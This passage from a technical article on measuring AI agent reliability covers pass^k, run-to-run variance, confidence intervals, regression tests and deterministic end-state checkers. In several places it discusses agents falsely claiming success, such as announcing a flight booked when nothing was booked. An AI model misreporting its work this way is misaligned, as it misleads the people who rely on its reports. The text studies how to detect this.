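Business tasks often don't meet the second condition. Kimi-K3's pass@20 of 94% was measured with a fresh copy of the database for each run, so it doesn't show that an operator could keep retrying in a live system until the task succeeds. In the 12-model analysis, 43% of failed runs left at least one unintended extra change, such as a duplicate record. The next attempt in a live system would start from those damaged records unless the operator could undo the changes.

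pass^k suits a task that an agent will repeat without supervision, where each failure is costly. If an agent prepares the same report every working day and succeeds 95% of the time, its pass^5 is 77%, so about one week in four will contain a failure. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the standard should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant to somebody who reviews its work and still be unacceptable when its output takes effect immediately.

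For an operator who handles many different requests once each, the ordinary success rate determines how many will fail. On 1,000 requests like those in Thinkingbox, Astra would fail about 417 and Kimi-K3 about 426, even though their pass^20 scores differ greatly.

Pass^20 also gives a clue to whether the operator can reduce the failures. The tasks that Astra never solved account for 70% of its failed runs, so sending those kinds of requests to a person would avoid most of its failures. For Kimi-K3, the same step would avoid only 14%.

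No single k suits all these uses. If evaluators publish the number of successes and runs for every task, readers can calculate both measures for any k up to the number of runs and see which tasks an agent failed in every run.

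## How many runs are enough

An agent that passes 20 of 20 runs may still fail the next one, because 20 runs give only an estimate of how often it succeeds. The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on how much results vary between runs with the same setup, and on whether the evaluator wants to assess the agent on one task, one benchmark or a whole kind of work.

### Why identical runs differ

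Above temperature 0, a model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely ones. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab of why runs differ even at temperature 0. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers, and rounding means that the order can affect the result. On an ordinary computer, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different answer from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). If two tokens are almost equally likely, such a small difference can change which one the model picks.

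A company that rents a model over the internet also cannot tell which model it is using from the name alone. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, note that providers switch the model behind a name without notice. A container's label can also later refer to different contents. Only a digest, a fingerprint computed from the container's contents, identifies the environment for certain, and none of the eight agent-benchmark papers they audited gave one.

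Time and memory limits also affect results. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), these limits can change a coding benchmark's scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. Terminal-Bench now sets its limits by running each task with far more time, processing power and memory than it should need, then choosing lower limits that leave the scores unchanged.

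| Source of variation | What an evaluator can fix | What only repeated runs can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling by the agent's model | Temperature and similar settings | Which tokens the model picks |
| Numerical differences | Hardware and serving software, on the evaluator's own machines | The effect of server load on a hosted model |
| Simulated user | The user's model and instructions | What the user writes in each run |
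| Timing | Limits on time, processor and memory | Delays in tools and services |
| Tools and websites | Local copies in a container with a digest | Changes in live services |
| Hosted model | The most specific version name on offer | Builds and routing behind that name |

Results can vary a lot even when everything in the middle column is fixed. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, using two hosted models and 52 runs per agent-model pairing. They scored each finished program by its AUROC on a million flights that the agents never saw. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. Almost none of this variation came from the check, since retraining and rescoring a finished program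 changed its score by only about 0.0002.

An evaluator should fix whatever will be fixed in real use and sample the rest across runs. If customers will use the agent at temperature 1, testing it at temperature 0 may give a different success rate.

### Sixty thousand runs of SWE-bench Verified

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much a benchmark score varies when the same setup is run repeatedly. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses, at each model's recommended temperature and at temperature 0. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total.

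Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, so a lead of two or three points between two agents that each ran once could be luck. At temperature 0, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points and exceeded 1.5 in three of the six combinations. It was never lower than at the recommended temperature, although ten scores are too few to establish that temperature 0 makes results less stable. DeepSWE-preview did perform worse at temperature 0, solving 20.4% of the tasks compared with 31.4% at temperature 1 in the same harness.

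If a benchmark had 50 similar tasks instead of 500, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would rise to about 4.7, because the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

Runs of the same task usually diverge near the start. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change a class in the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched one file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

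A task that needs only a single response leaves much less room for results to vary between runs. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three hosted models 150 requests that each needed one response containing the right tool calls. They kept every setting fixed, with temperature at 0, and repeated each request ten times. The verdict changed between repeats on one request for Llama 3.1 8B, three for Llama 3.3 70B and four for Gemini 3.5 Flash, or 0.7% to 2.7% of requests. The researchers warn against applying these rates to agents that work in several steps, where an early difference can change the later steps.

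The paper also reports that small changes to the wording or layout of requests that kept their meaning moved results 11 to 58 times as much as plain repetition. That comparison is faulty because it divides a standard deviation across individual requests by a standard deviation of whole-benchmark scores, which is naturally far smaller. If we instead divide by the appendix's figures for individual requests under plain repetition, the ratio is about 1 for Llama 3.3 70B, 1.7 for Gemini and 4.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. Rewording still moves results more than repetition does for two of the three models, but that is not a reason to stop repeating runs.

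### Agents that repeat the same mistake

An agent whose results vary little between runs needs fewer runs to measure, but its consistency is weak evidence that it is right. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), agents made decisions such as whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate a suspicious transaction. The study includes more than 4,700 runs at temperature 0 on three benchmarks of 50 cases each. It counts an agent as deterministic on a case if every run reached the same decision.

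The small model Qwen2.5 7B was deterministic on all 50 transaction cases but right on 38% of them. Much of its consistency came from giving the same answer regardless of the evidence, since it chose "investigate" for 76% of the cases. Claude Opus 4.5 was deterministic on 72% of the cases and right on 68.7%.

Across 21 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between determinism and accuracy was −0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.31. The study detected no correlation but did not rule one out, because the interval includes moderate negative and weaker positive values. An earlier version reported a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and faithfulness to the evidence, rather than accuracy, but it used reconstructed data that Khatchadourian later replaced with measured runs.

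The number of runs per case also varied, from three to eight on the transaction benchmark. Fewer runs make an agent look more deterministic, just as they make its outcomes look more consistent. An agent that makes its usual decision 90% of the time has a 73% chance of making it in all three runs, but only a 43% chance of making it in all eight.

### What a count of successes can establish

Suppose an agent passes 20 of 20 runs of one task. A true success rate of 100% would explain this, but so would 95%, which produces 20 straight successes about a third of the time. The usual way to set a limit is to find the rate *p* at which the result would happen only 5% of the time:

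p^20 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86.

If an agent succeeds in all 20 of its runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is 86%. An agent with a success rate of 86% would have a pass^20 of only 5%.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the rate of a rare fault. If an evaluator sees no false completions in 50 runs, the bound *f* satisfies (1 − f)^50 = 0.05, so f is about 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation, in this case 6%. This is a bound on false completions as a share of all runs. If only 10 of the 50 runs failed, the agent had only 10 chances to misreport a failure, and the upper bound among failed runs is 26%. If all 50 succeeded, the runs provide no evidence about how the agent reports failure.

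High reliability takes many runs to establish, and even one failure raises the number considerably.

| Success rate to establish, with 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of runs in advance, because an evaluator who keeps adding runs after each failure until the results look good will claim 95% reliability too often. The runs also have to be independent. Fifty runs in one hour on the same busy server may share the same conditions, so it is safer to spread them over several days.

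When an agent passes some runs and fails others, an evaluator usually reports a two-sided confidence interval for the success rate. The simplest 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate over *n* runs. This formula fails when every run has the same result, because the interval then has zero width.

The *Wilson interval* avoids this by calculating the expected error from each candidate rate *p* instead of the observed one. It includes every *p* for which

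|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The *exact interval*, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial probabilities directly. It excludes any rate that gives a probability below 2.5% to a result at least as high as the observed one, or to a result at least as low.

| Successes | Simple 95% interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 100% to 100% | 68% to 100% | 63% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
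| 41 of 50 | 71% to 93% | 69% to 90% | 69% to 91% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |

(For 20 of 20, the exact interval starts at 83% instead of 86% because it allows for a 2.5% error on each side, not 5% on one.)

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more, whatever the true rate is, so it is often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage is closer to 95% on average but falls below it for some true rates. The exact interval is better for claims about safety, and Wilson is fine for most other reporting. Papers should state which one they report, since the two are easy to mix up. Khatchadourian, for example, labels the interval for 8 of 8 as Wilson but gives the exact one.

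### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

Running each of 20 tasks 20 times gives an evaluator 400 results, but they are not 400 independent pieces of evidence about how well the agent works in general. If the agent cannot handle refunds, it will fail all 20 runs of a refund task, and the evaluator will learn almost nothing more about other tasks from the last 19 runs than from the first.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose there are *M* tasks with *n* runs each. Let *B* be the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and let *W* be the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, which measures the variation between runs of one task. The variance of the average score is then

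B/M + W/(M × n).

More runs per task shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the average success rate is 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. Even an unlimited number of runs of the same 20 tasks would only reduce the standard error to about 7.1 points.

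Those figures are for the wider population of tasks that the 20 represent. If only these 20 tasks are of interest, the first term disappears and the standard error is 2.0 points. A paper can estimate performance on either set of tasks, but it has to state which.

Evaluators can get the wider interval without any formula by *resampling by task*, a form of the bootstrap:

1. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
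2. Keep all the runs of each task drawn.
3. Calculate the score on this new set.
4. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) resamples its results 5,000 times for 136 coding tasks with four runs each. Resampling also works for pass^k and false-completion rates, as long as the evaluator recalculates the whole measure, including its denominator, each time.

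The resulting interval can be wide even when an agent's score barely changes between trials. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026), one agent solved 9 or 10 of 26 tasks in each of its four trials. Resampling by task gives a 95% interval of 5.75 to 13.5 tasks. The similar scores indicate that the agent would score about the same on these tasks again, but 26 tasks are too few to predict its score on others precisely.

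Resampling assumes that the test tasks are representative of the work the agent will do. If a company tests its agent only on refunds and then uses it for bookings, neither more runs nor a wider interval will correct for the difference.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator can run an agent 400 times. The agent succeeds 70% of the time, and half of the variance is between tasks and half is between runs of the same task (B = W = 0.105). The table shows the results of four ways to divide the 400 runs among tasks.

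| Division of 400 runs | Standard error for similar tasks in general | Standard error for these tasks only | Lower bound for a task that passes every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 2.3 points | 1.6 points | 5% |
| 100 tasks, 4 runs each | 3.6 points | 1.6 points | 47% |
| 40 tasks, 10 runs each | 5.4 points | 1.6 points | 74% |
| 20 tasks, 20 runs each | 7.4 points | 1.6 points | 86% |

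Spreading the runs over as many tasks as possible gives the best estimate of an agent's average success rate on a kind of work. But one run per task can't show whether the agent completes the same task consistently, and a firm conclusion about a single task takes dozens of runs of that task.

Repeated runs improve the estimate of an agent's average success rate less when its results on each task are more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, Astra attempted 50 tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 of them in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. If its success rate is used as an estimate for similar tasks in general, the standard error is about 4.7 percentage points after one run per task and 4.6 after five. Using the same 250 runs on 250 different tasks would have reduced it to about 2.1.

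However, each new task costs money, because someone has to write it and test its checker. If a task costs *C* times as much as a run, about √(C × W/B) runs per task give the most precise average for a given budget. With C = 50, that is seven runs for the agent in the table and two for Astra.

Evaluators who cannot add tasks can still make the score more precise by giving more runs to tasks whose results vary more. If every task gets the same number of runs, halving the error takes about four times as many. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) allocates runs unevenly and reduces the variance of the score by 13% to 34% on average for the same budget. Each task must still count equally in the final score, or the tasks with more runs will have too much weight.

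Another option is to repeat only some of the tasks. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran 880 programming problems once and a random 220 of them a second time, then used the number of disagreements to estimate how reliable the unrepeated results were. For single answers to coding problems, this method gave narrower intervals in 15 of 16 cases than choosing the same number of runs at random, and the median reduction was 31%. For recorded agent runs, it gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 cases. The method helps most when repeated runs agree, so it is a poor default for agents whose results vary.

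An operator who needs to know both the average success rate and how reliable the agent is on a few critical tasks can divide the runs between the two. Of 400 runs, 200 could go to two runs each of 100 varied tasks, enough to estimate the average and the variation between runs. The other 200 are enough to run each of the three tasks where failure would do the most harm 59 times. If all 59 runs of a task succeeded, the operator could be 95% confident that the agent's success rate on that task is at least 95%.

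## Regression tests between versions of an agent

Any change to an agent's model, prompt, tools or harness can make it worse at tasks it used to complete, and such changes are frequent. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five open-source coding harnesses, four of which put out 10 to 18 releases a week. They traced several losses of quality in one harness, Qwen Code, to specific changes, all of which had passed the project's automated software tests.

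### Why an ordinary test breaks down

An ordinary software test runs a program once on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an agent may have several acceptable outputs for the same request, and that the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next.

Suppose a test suite has 50 tasks and the agent completes each of them 98% of the time. If developers run each task once and block a release whenever any task fails, they will block 64% of releases even if the agent hasn't changed. A single run can also miss real faults. If a change cuts the agent's success rate on one task from 98% to 60%, a single run of that task will miss the drop 60% of the time.

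*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper takes this as a sign that the provider had silently changed something, but with so few runs, chance would explain the result just as well.

A regression test checks whether an agent's success rate has fallen since the last version. This takes repeated runs, and the result has a margin of error.

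### Pass, fail or inconclusive

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an open-source testing library with three verdicts instead of two. In the simplest case, developers test one version against a required success rate, such as 85%. The library runs the task repeatedly and calculates the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate. The verdict is *pass* if the whole interval is at or above 85%, *fail* if the whole interval is below it, and *inconclusive* otherwise.

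An agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs gets an inconclusive verdict, because the interval runs from 79% to 96% and so includes the 85% threshold. An agent that succeeds in 90 of 100 runs gets the same verdict. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the agent passes, because the lower end of the interval is just above 85%.

AgentAssay compares two versions with a significance test, such as Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both versions had the same success rate. Developers choose a margin, the smallest fall in success rate that matters to them. The verdict is *fail* if the fall is statistically significant and at least as large as the margin. It is *pass* if the fall is not significant and there were enough runs to have a good chance of detecting a fall the size of the margin. Any other result is inconclusive and goes to a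 person for a decision.

The condition on passing is valuable because a test with very few runs can miss a large fall. With five runs of each version, even a fall from 90% to 50% would usually not be significant. The condition on failing, however, makes the rule miss a true fall equal to the margin about half the time, no matter how many runs there are. If the margin and the true fall are both 10 percentage points, for example, the measured fall will be smaller than 10 points about half the time. Bhardwaj instead states that the rule catches such a fall 90% of the time with enough runs. Developers who want to catch a 10-point fall need to set a smaller margin, such as 5 points.

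### Runs needed to detect a fall

Suppose developers want to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 90% chance of catching a real fall, which is the test's *power*. If they measure both versions, each needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 214 runs.

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on a standard normal curve that leave 5% and 10% in the upper tail. The next bracket is the sum of the two versions' single-run variances, and the divisor is the square of the fall.

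If the developers already know that the old version succeeds 90% of the time, only the new version's runs add uncertainty:

n = (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1² ≈ 101 runs.

Measuring both versions therefore takes about 428 runs in total, more than four times as many. A baseline counts as known only if it comes from a very large number of runs under the same conditions.

| Fall in success rate | Runs of the new version, baseline known | Runs of each version, both measured |
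|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 362 | 745 |
| 90% to 80% | 101 | 214 |
| 90% to 70% | 29 | 64 |
| 99% to 90% | 37 | 106 |

The last row supports Anthropic's recommendation that regression suites consist of tasks the agent passes nearly every time. Difficult tasks can move into the suite once the agent has mastered them. Results on such tasks vary little, so detecting a drop in the pass rate takes fewer runs.

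Testing many tasks separately takes more runs. If developers compare two identical versions on 50 tasks, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, they will get at least one false alarm 92% of the time. AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest of 50 p-values to be below 0.1% to count as significant. At that threshold, detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% on one of those tasks takes about 478 runs of each version.

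In their main experiment, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 releases of Qwen Code twice on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using the same language model throughout. The releases succeeded in 23% to 39% of their runs, with no significant trend over time. They attribute the differences between releases to changes in the harness, because the two runs of a task gave the same result 87.7% of the time. But the remaining disagreement gives each release's score a standard error of about 2.5 points, so by chance alone the best and worst of 35 identical releases would typically differ by about 10 points. The actual gap of 16 points suggests that some of the differences were real, but 100 runs per release are too few to tell which.

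### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A *sequential test* can save runs by checking the evidence after each one. AgentAssay uses a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The developers choose an acceptable success rate, here 90%, and a rate that counts as a regression, here 80%. The program then keeps a running score, which starts at zero:

1. After a success, it adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, because a success is slightly less likely at 80% than at 90%.
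2. After a failure, it adds ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.693, because a failure is twice as likely at 80%.
3. If the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, the test stops and the agent passes.
4. If the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, the test stops and the agent fails.
5. Otherwise, the program runs the agent again.

The limits in steps 3 and 4 come from two error rates: a 5% chance of failing a good version and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. A version passes after 20 successes in a row and fails after five failures in a row. Each failure cancels out about six successes, so a version with one failure needs 25 successes to pass.

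If the true success rate is either 90% or 80%, this test takes about 54 runs on average, roughly half the 101 needed by a test with a fixed number of runs. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives an average of 34 runs for an agent at 80%, but the paper's own formula gives about 54.) The test takes longest when the true rate is between the two. At about 85%, it takes 80 runs on average and sometimes far more, so developers need to set a maximum number of runs and accept an inconclusive verdict if they reach it.

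The saving depends on knowing the baseline, because the test compares the new version with a fixed 90%. If that figure came from 45 successes in 50 runs, the old version's true rate could be between 79% and 96%. The test could then fail a new version that is as good as the old one.

A sequential test also needs limits designed for repeated checking. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating poker-playing agents, simulated 2,000 comparisons with no true advantage. An evaluator who watched an ordinary confidence interval continuously and stopped at the first favourable result would have claimed an advantage in 61% of them. AgentAssay's procedure for approving releases carries a similar risk, because it collects runs with the sequential test and then judges them with an ordinary significance test. Wald's method requires developers to fix the stopping rule in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts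 II* (2026) describes newer "anytime-valid" methods, whose guarantees hold whenever the evaluator stops.

### What AgentAssay's experiment found

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay with five models on online shopping, customer support and coding tasks. The experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227. The main experiment compared several ways of checking for a regression.

| Method | New runs per check | Saving | Reported power |
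|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | – | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| Sequential test with behavioural fingerprints | 20 | 80% | 86% |
| Full system, using recorded runs | 0 | 100% | 94% |

Every agent passed every run in this experiment, which explains much of the table. The two methods that measure only success have a power of 0% because success never fell. The saving of 78% is a best case, since a sequential test reaches a pass fastest when there are no failures. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the saving would be closer to half.

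A *behavioural fingerprint* summarises a run in 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what the run cost. AgentAssay compares the average fingerprints of two versions, allowing for how much fingerprints normally vary between runs. The 86% is the share of comparisons in which it detected a difference. But Bhardwaj describes no deliberate change to the agents, and if the versions were the same, every detection was a false alarm. Tests with planted regressions are still in preparation.

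Two other details weaken the result. The comparison includes 250 checks of 100 runs each, which would take 25,000 separate runs, so the checks must have shared runs and cannot be independent. The tasks were also very small, so the results may not carry over to long ones. Average usage ranged from 106 to 561 tokens per run, and no model cost more than about a third of a cent per run.

Even a reliable fingerprint would measure behaviour rather than completion. The early releases of Qwen Code used about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest nearly 668,000, with no significant change in the share of tasks solved. A fingerprint would rightly register the increase as a large change in behaviour, and the developers would want to know about the cost. Conversely, an agent that starts returning the wrong item may use the same tools in the same order and write an equally long message, leaving its fingerprint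 almost unchanged. A changed fingerprint is a reason to run the tasks again with a proper check of the end state.

The full system's "zero-cost" result has a more basic problem, which is that recorded runs of the old version can't show whether the new version finishes the task. Bhardwaj acknowledges in the paper's theory that detecting regressions generally requires new runs of the new version. Developers can reuse the old version's recorded runs as the baseline, which halves the number of new runs when both versions need the same number. They can also search the recordings for past mistakes.

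Recordings are more useful for studying one particular failure. *Chronicle* (2026) explains that running an agent again rarely reproduces the events that led to a failure, so it replays a recorded run with one component changed and everything else held fixed. This can show whether a repair changes the faulty step. However, once the agent takes a different action, the recorded tool results may no longer apply, and only a live run can show whether the agent finishes the task.

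### Comparing versions task by task

Tasks differ widely in difficulty, so comparing two overall scores is imprecise. If both versions attempt the same tasks, evaluators can remove much of this variation by comparing the results for each task.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, did this with repeated runs of the desktop tasks in OSWorld. They used two tests. *McNemar's test* counts the tasks that only the new version solves in every run (b) and those that only the old version solves in every run (c). It then calculates

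χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the old version reliably solves 75 of 100 tasks and the new one 65. An ordinary comparison of the totals gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the fall could easily be due to chance. If both versions reliably solve the same 60 tasks, then only the new version solves another 5 (b) and only the old version another 15 (c), which gives χ² = 100/20 = 5 and a p-value of about 0.03. The 80 tasks on which the versions agree do not affect this result.

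McNemar's test does not count a task that drops from two successes in three runs to none, because neither version solves it every time. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* includes such changes. It takes the difference between versions in the number of successes on each task, ranks the differences by size, and tests whether the gains outweigh the losses.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to make agents more consistent by giving them plans drawn from their earlier runs and refining the plans over two rounds. After the first round, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate had fallen only slightly, from 73.1% to 71.3%, but the number of tasks it solved in all three runs had fallen by a net 15, a decline that was significant in both tests. GPT-5 improved under the same treatment.

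McNemar's test measures only the balance of gains and losses. If a new model reliably solves 15 new tasks and loses 15 old ones, the result is zero, although customers who relied on the lost tasks would notice. Developers therefore need to look at the list of lost tasks as well as the total. They cannot easily predict which tasks a new version will lose. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared five pairs of successive open-weight models and found no warning sign that worked in every case.

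### Locating a fault without running the model

A fall in overall success doesn't show which part of the agent is at fault. *CASPER* (2026) adopts an earlier proposal to judge *slices* (groups of related test cases), because a single case is too unreliable and an overall score is too coarse.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, applied a similar idea to the ordinary code around the language model. Their agent takes food and drink orders. Separate layers of code recognise product names, screen out malicious messages, recalculate prices and decide when to pass a request on. Each layer has its own tests, none of which calls the language model. The tests give the same result every time, so a single failure indicates a real change. The suite has 238 cases, and 225 of them run in 2.4 seconds, while one live conversation with the agent typically takes 73 seconds.

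The researchers broke seven layers, one at a time. Breaking six of them lowered the overall score by only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points each, while the score on the broken layer's slice of test cases fell by 25 to 91 points. When they disabled the screening of malicious messages, for example, 12 of that layer's 19 test cases failed, but those 12 were only 5% of the whole suite. Breaking the seventh layer, which recognises product names, lowered the overall score by 26 points because many other layers depend on it. The broken layer's slice was the worst affected in five of the seven experiments and among the three worst in all of them.

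These results show that the slices can locate a fault they were written to detect. Real faults are harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues restored two bugs from the agent's history, and neither changed the score of any slice. In another incident, a repair to the order-confirmation step made the agent fail to place about half the orders customers had explicitly confirmed. A language model judging the conversations barely registered the problem, and people found it by reading the conversations. The slice that should have covered this step had no test cases, though the harness does report an empty slice as "uncovered" instead of giving it a perfect score.

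Zhang and colleagues call their suite a drift detector. A pass means that a layer still behaves as it did when they recorded the baseline, even if that behaviour was wrong. Because the language model never runs, the suite cannot show whether the agent completes an order. It takes few resources to run, so it suits testing every change to the code, alongside less frequent tests of the whole agent.

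### Tools and guidance

agentrial, an open-source tool for testing agents, runs each case 10 times by default and reports a Wilson interval. It compares versions with Fisher's exact test and can block a change if the fall is significant. Ten runs are enough to catch only a collapse. If the old version passed all 10, the new one must fail at least 5 of its 10 runs before a two-sided test gives a p-value below 0.05. An agent whose true success rate had dropped from 100% to 80% would do so about 3% of the time.

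The larger problem is that agentrial's documentation lists tests of the agent's answer, tool calls, cost and speed, but none of the end state. In one example, the agent is asked to book a flight to Rome. The test requires it to finish without an error, search for flights to Rome's airport, stay within limits on cost and time, and include the words "confirmed" and "Rome" in its answer. An agent that searched for flights, booked nothing and announced that the flight was confirmed would pass. Repeating the test 100 times would give a narrow confidence interval for the pass rate, but that rate would still count false confirmations as successes. Developers can avoid this by writing their own wrapper that looks up the reservation and adds it to the output that agentrial tests.

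Anthropic's guide uses the same task to make this distinction, defining the outcome of a flight booking as whether the reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent says at the end. Anthropic recommends several runs per task, a clean environment for each run, and deterministic checks where possible. It also advises checking what the agent produced instead of requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, since agents often find valid approaches that the developers did not expect.

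| | Repeated runs | What decides success | Comparison of versions | Completion claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agentrial | 10 per case by default | Answer text, tool calls, cost and time, with an optional LLM judge | Wilson intervals and Fisher's exact test | Kept in the answer text, with no separate measure |
| AgentAssay | Fixed number or sequential test | The developer's own check of the final output | Three verdicts, with intervals and significance tests | No separate measure |
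| Anthropic's guide | Several per task | The end state where possible, plus other graders | Regression suites with a pass rate near 100%, but no particular test | Kept in the transcript, with no separate measure |

Two better-known tools, promptfoo and DeepEval, focus on output quality. Bhardwaj describes promptfoo as testing prompts against assertions and DeepEval as scoring qualities such as faithfulness to sources. According to the documentation of agentrial, a competitor, neither offers repeated runs with confidence intervals. Some smaller tools support paired comparisons. For example, aehf combines repeated runs and Wilson intervals with an exact McNemar's test, and benchtrace offers the same test paired by case.

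Anthropic's course page *continuous evals in ci* recommends running the test suite on a schedule and after any change to the files that steer the agent, reviewing any change that lowers the pass rate, and turning every incident in real use into a new test. Scores also vary when nothing has changed, so reviewers need a confidence interval or a paired statistical test to decide which drops to investigate.

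An agent can become less honest between versions while its success rate stays the same. Suppose both versions complete 80% of their runs, but the old one falsely claims success in 25% of its failures and the new one in 75%. A test of the success rate would miss this change, but the same runs can reveal it if the harness stores each completion claim beside the checker's verdict. By the formula for two measured versions, detecting a rise this large takes about 13 failed runs of each version, and so about 65 runs of each in total. Detecting a rise from 25% to 35% would take about 355 failed runs of each version, and so nearly 1,800 runs of each in total.

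## Repeated deterministic checking, step by step

Comparing two versions of an agent is fair only if every run starts, ends and gets its verdict in the same way. Repeated deterministic checking does this in eight steps:

1. Write the success condition as a program.
2. Test the program on good and bad end states.
3. Reset the environment.
4. Run the agent without giving it access to the program.
5. Record its completion claim.
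6. Wait until the outcome can no longer change.
7. Check the end state.
8. Repeat from step 3.

### Writing and testing the check

The program should test for the result itself, such as a refund of the right amount in the database. It should also check that the agent didn't change anything that had to stay the same. A program that checks only for a clean exit or for a file's existence can pass a run that didn't produce the result. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a test runner can finish without an error because it found no tests to run, and that a report generator can create an empty file.

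If the evaluator doesn't test the checking program, the program's faults will look like the agent's. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce research results. One fault was a check that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After a researcher fixed such faults and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

*AgentRewind* describes testing the checker for each of its 82 tasks on three end states. The checker must pass the state left by a reference solution. It must fail the untouched starting state, so that an agent can't pass by doing nothing. It must also fail the state left by a run that does the work in the wrong order. In one task, for example, the agent must remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover colleagues' work that no longer belongs to any branch. Removing the passwords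 first permanently destroys that work, so the checker must fail the resulting state even though it is nearly right.

A language model wrote the instruction, the checks and the reference solution for each of these tasks, so all three could share a misreading. In DeployBench, Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by running each checker on an independently built reference installation on a fresh machine. All 51 installations passed. Evaluators can also forge bad end states to test a checker. To pass validation, the checker in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) must reject forged completions and records with late effects missing.

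The program must also give the same verdict whenever it reads the same end state. To check this, *AgentRewind* audited the source code of all 82 checkers, 31,056 lines of Python, for anything that could differ between two readings of the same files. None of the checkers draws a random number, uses the network or generates a new identifier. Two read the clock. One uses it only to set file dates by a fixed offset, which doesn't affect the verdict. The other waits for a local service to start and gives up after a time limit, so a slow machine could turn a pass into a fail.

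A code audit can miss a source of variation, so it is worth also testing the checker directly. The evaluator can save a few end states, run the checker 20 times on each and see whether the verdict ever changes.

A sound check can also break later, so the evaluator should rerun the reference solution before each batch of runs.

### A clean start and a hidden check

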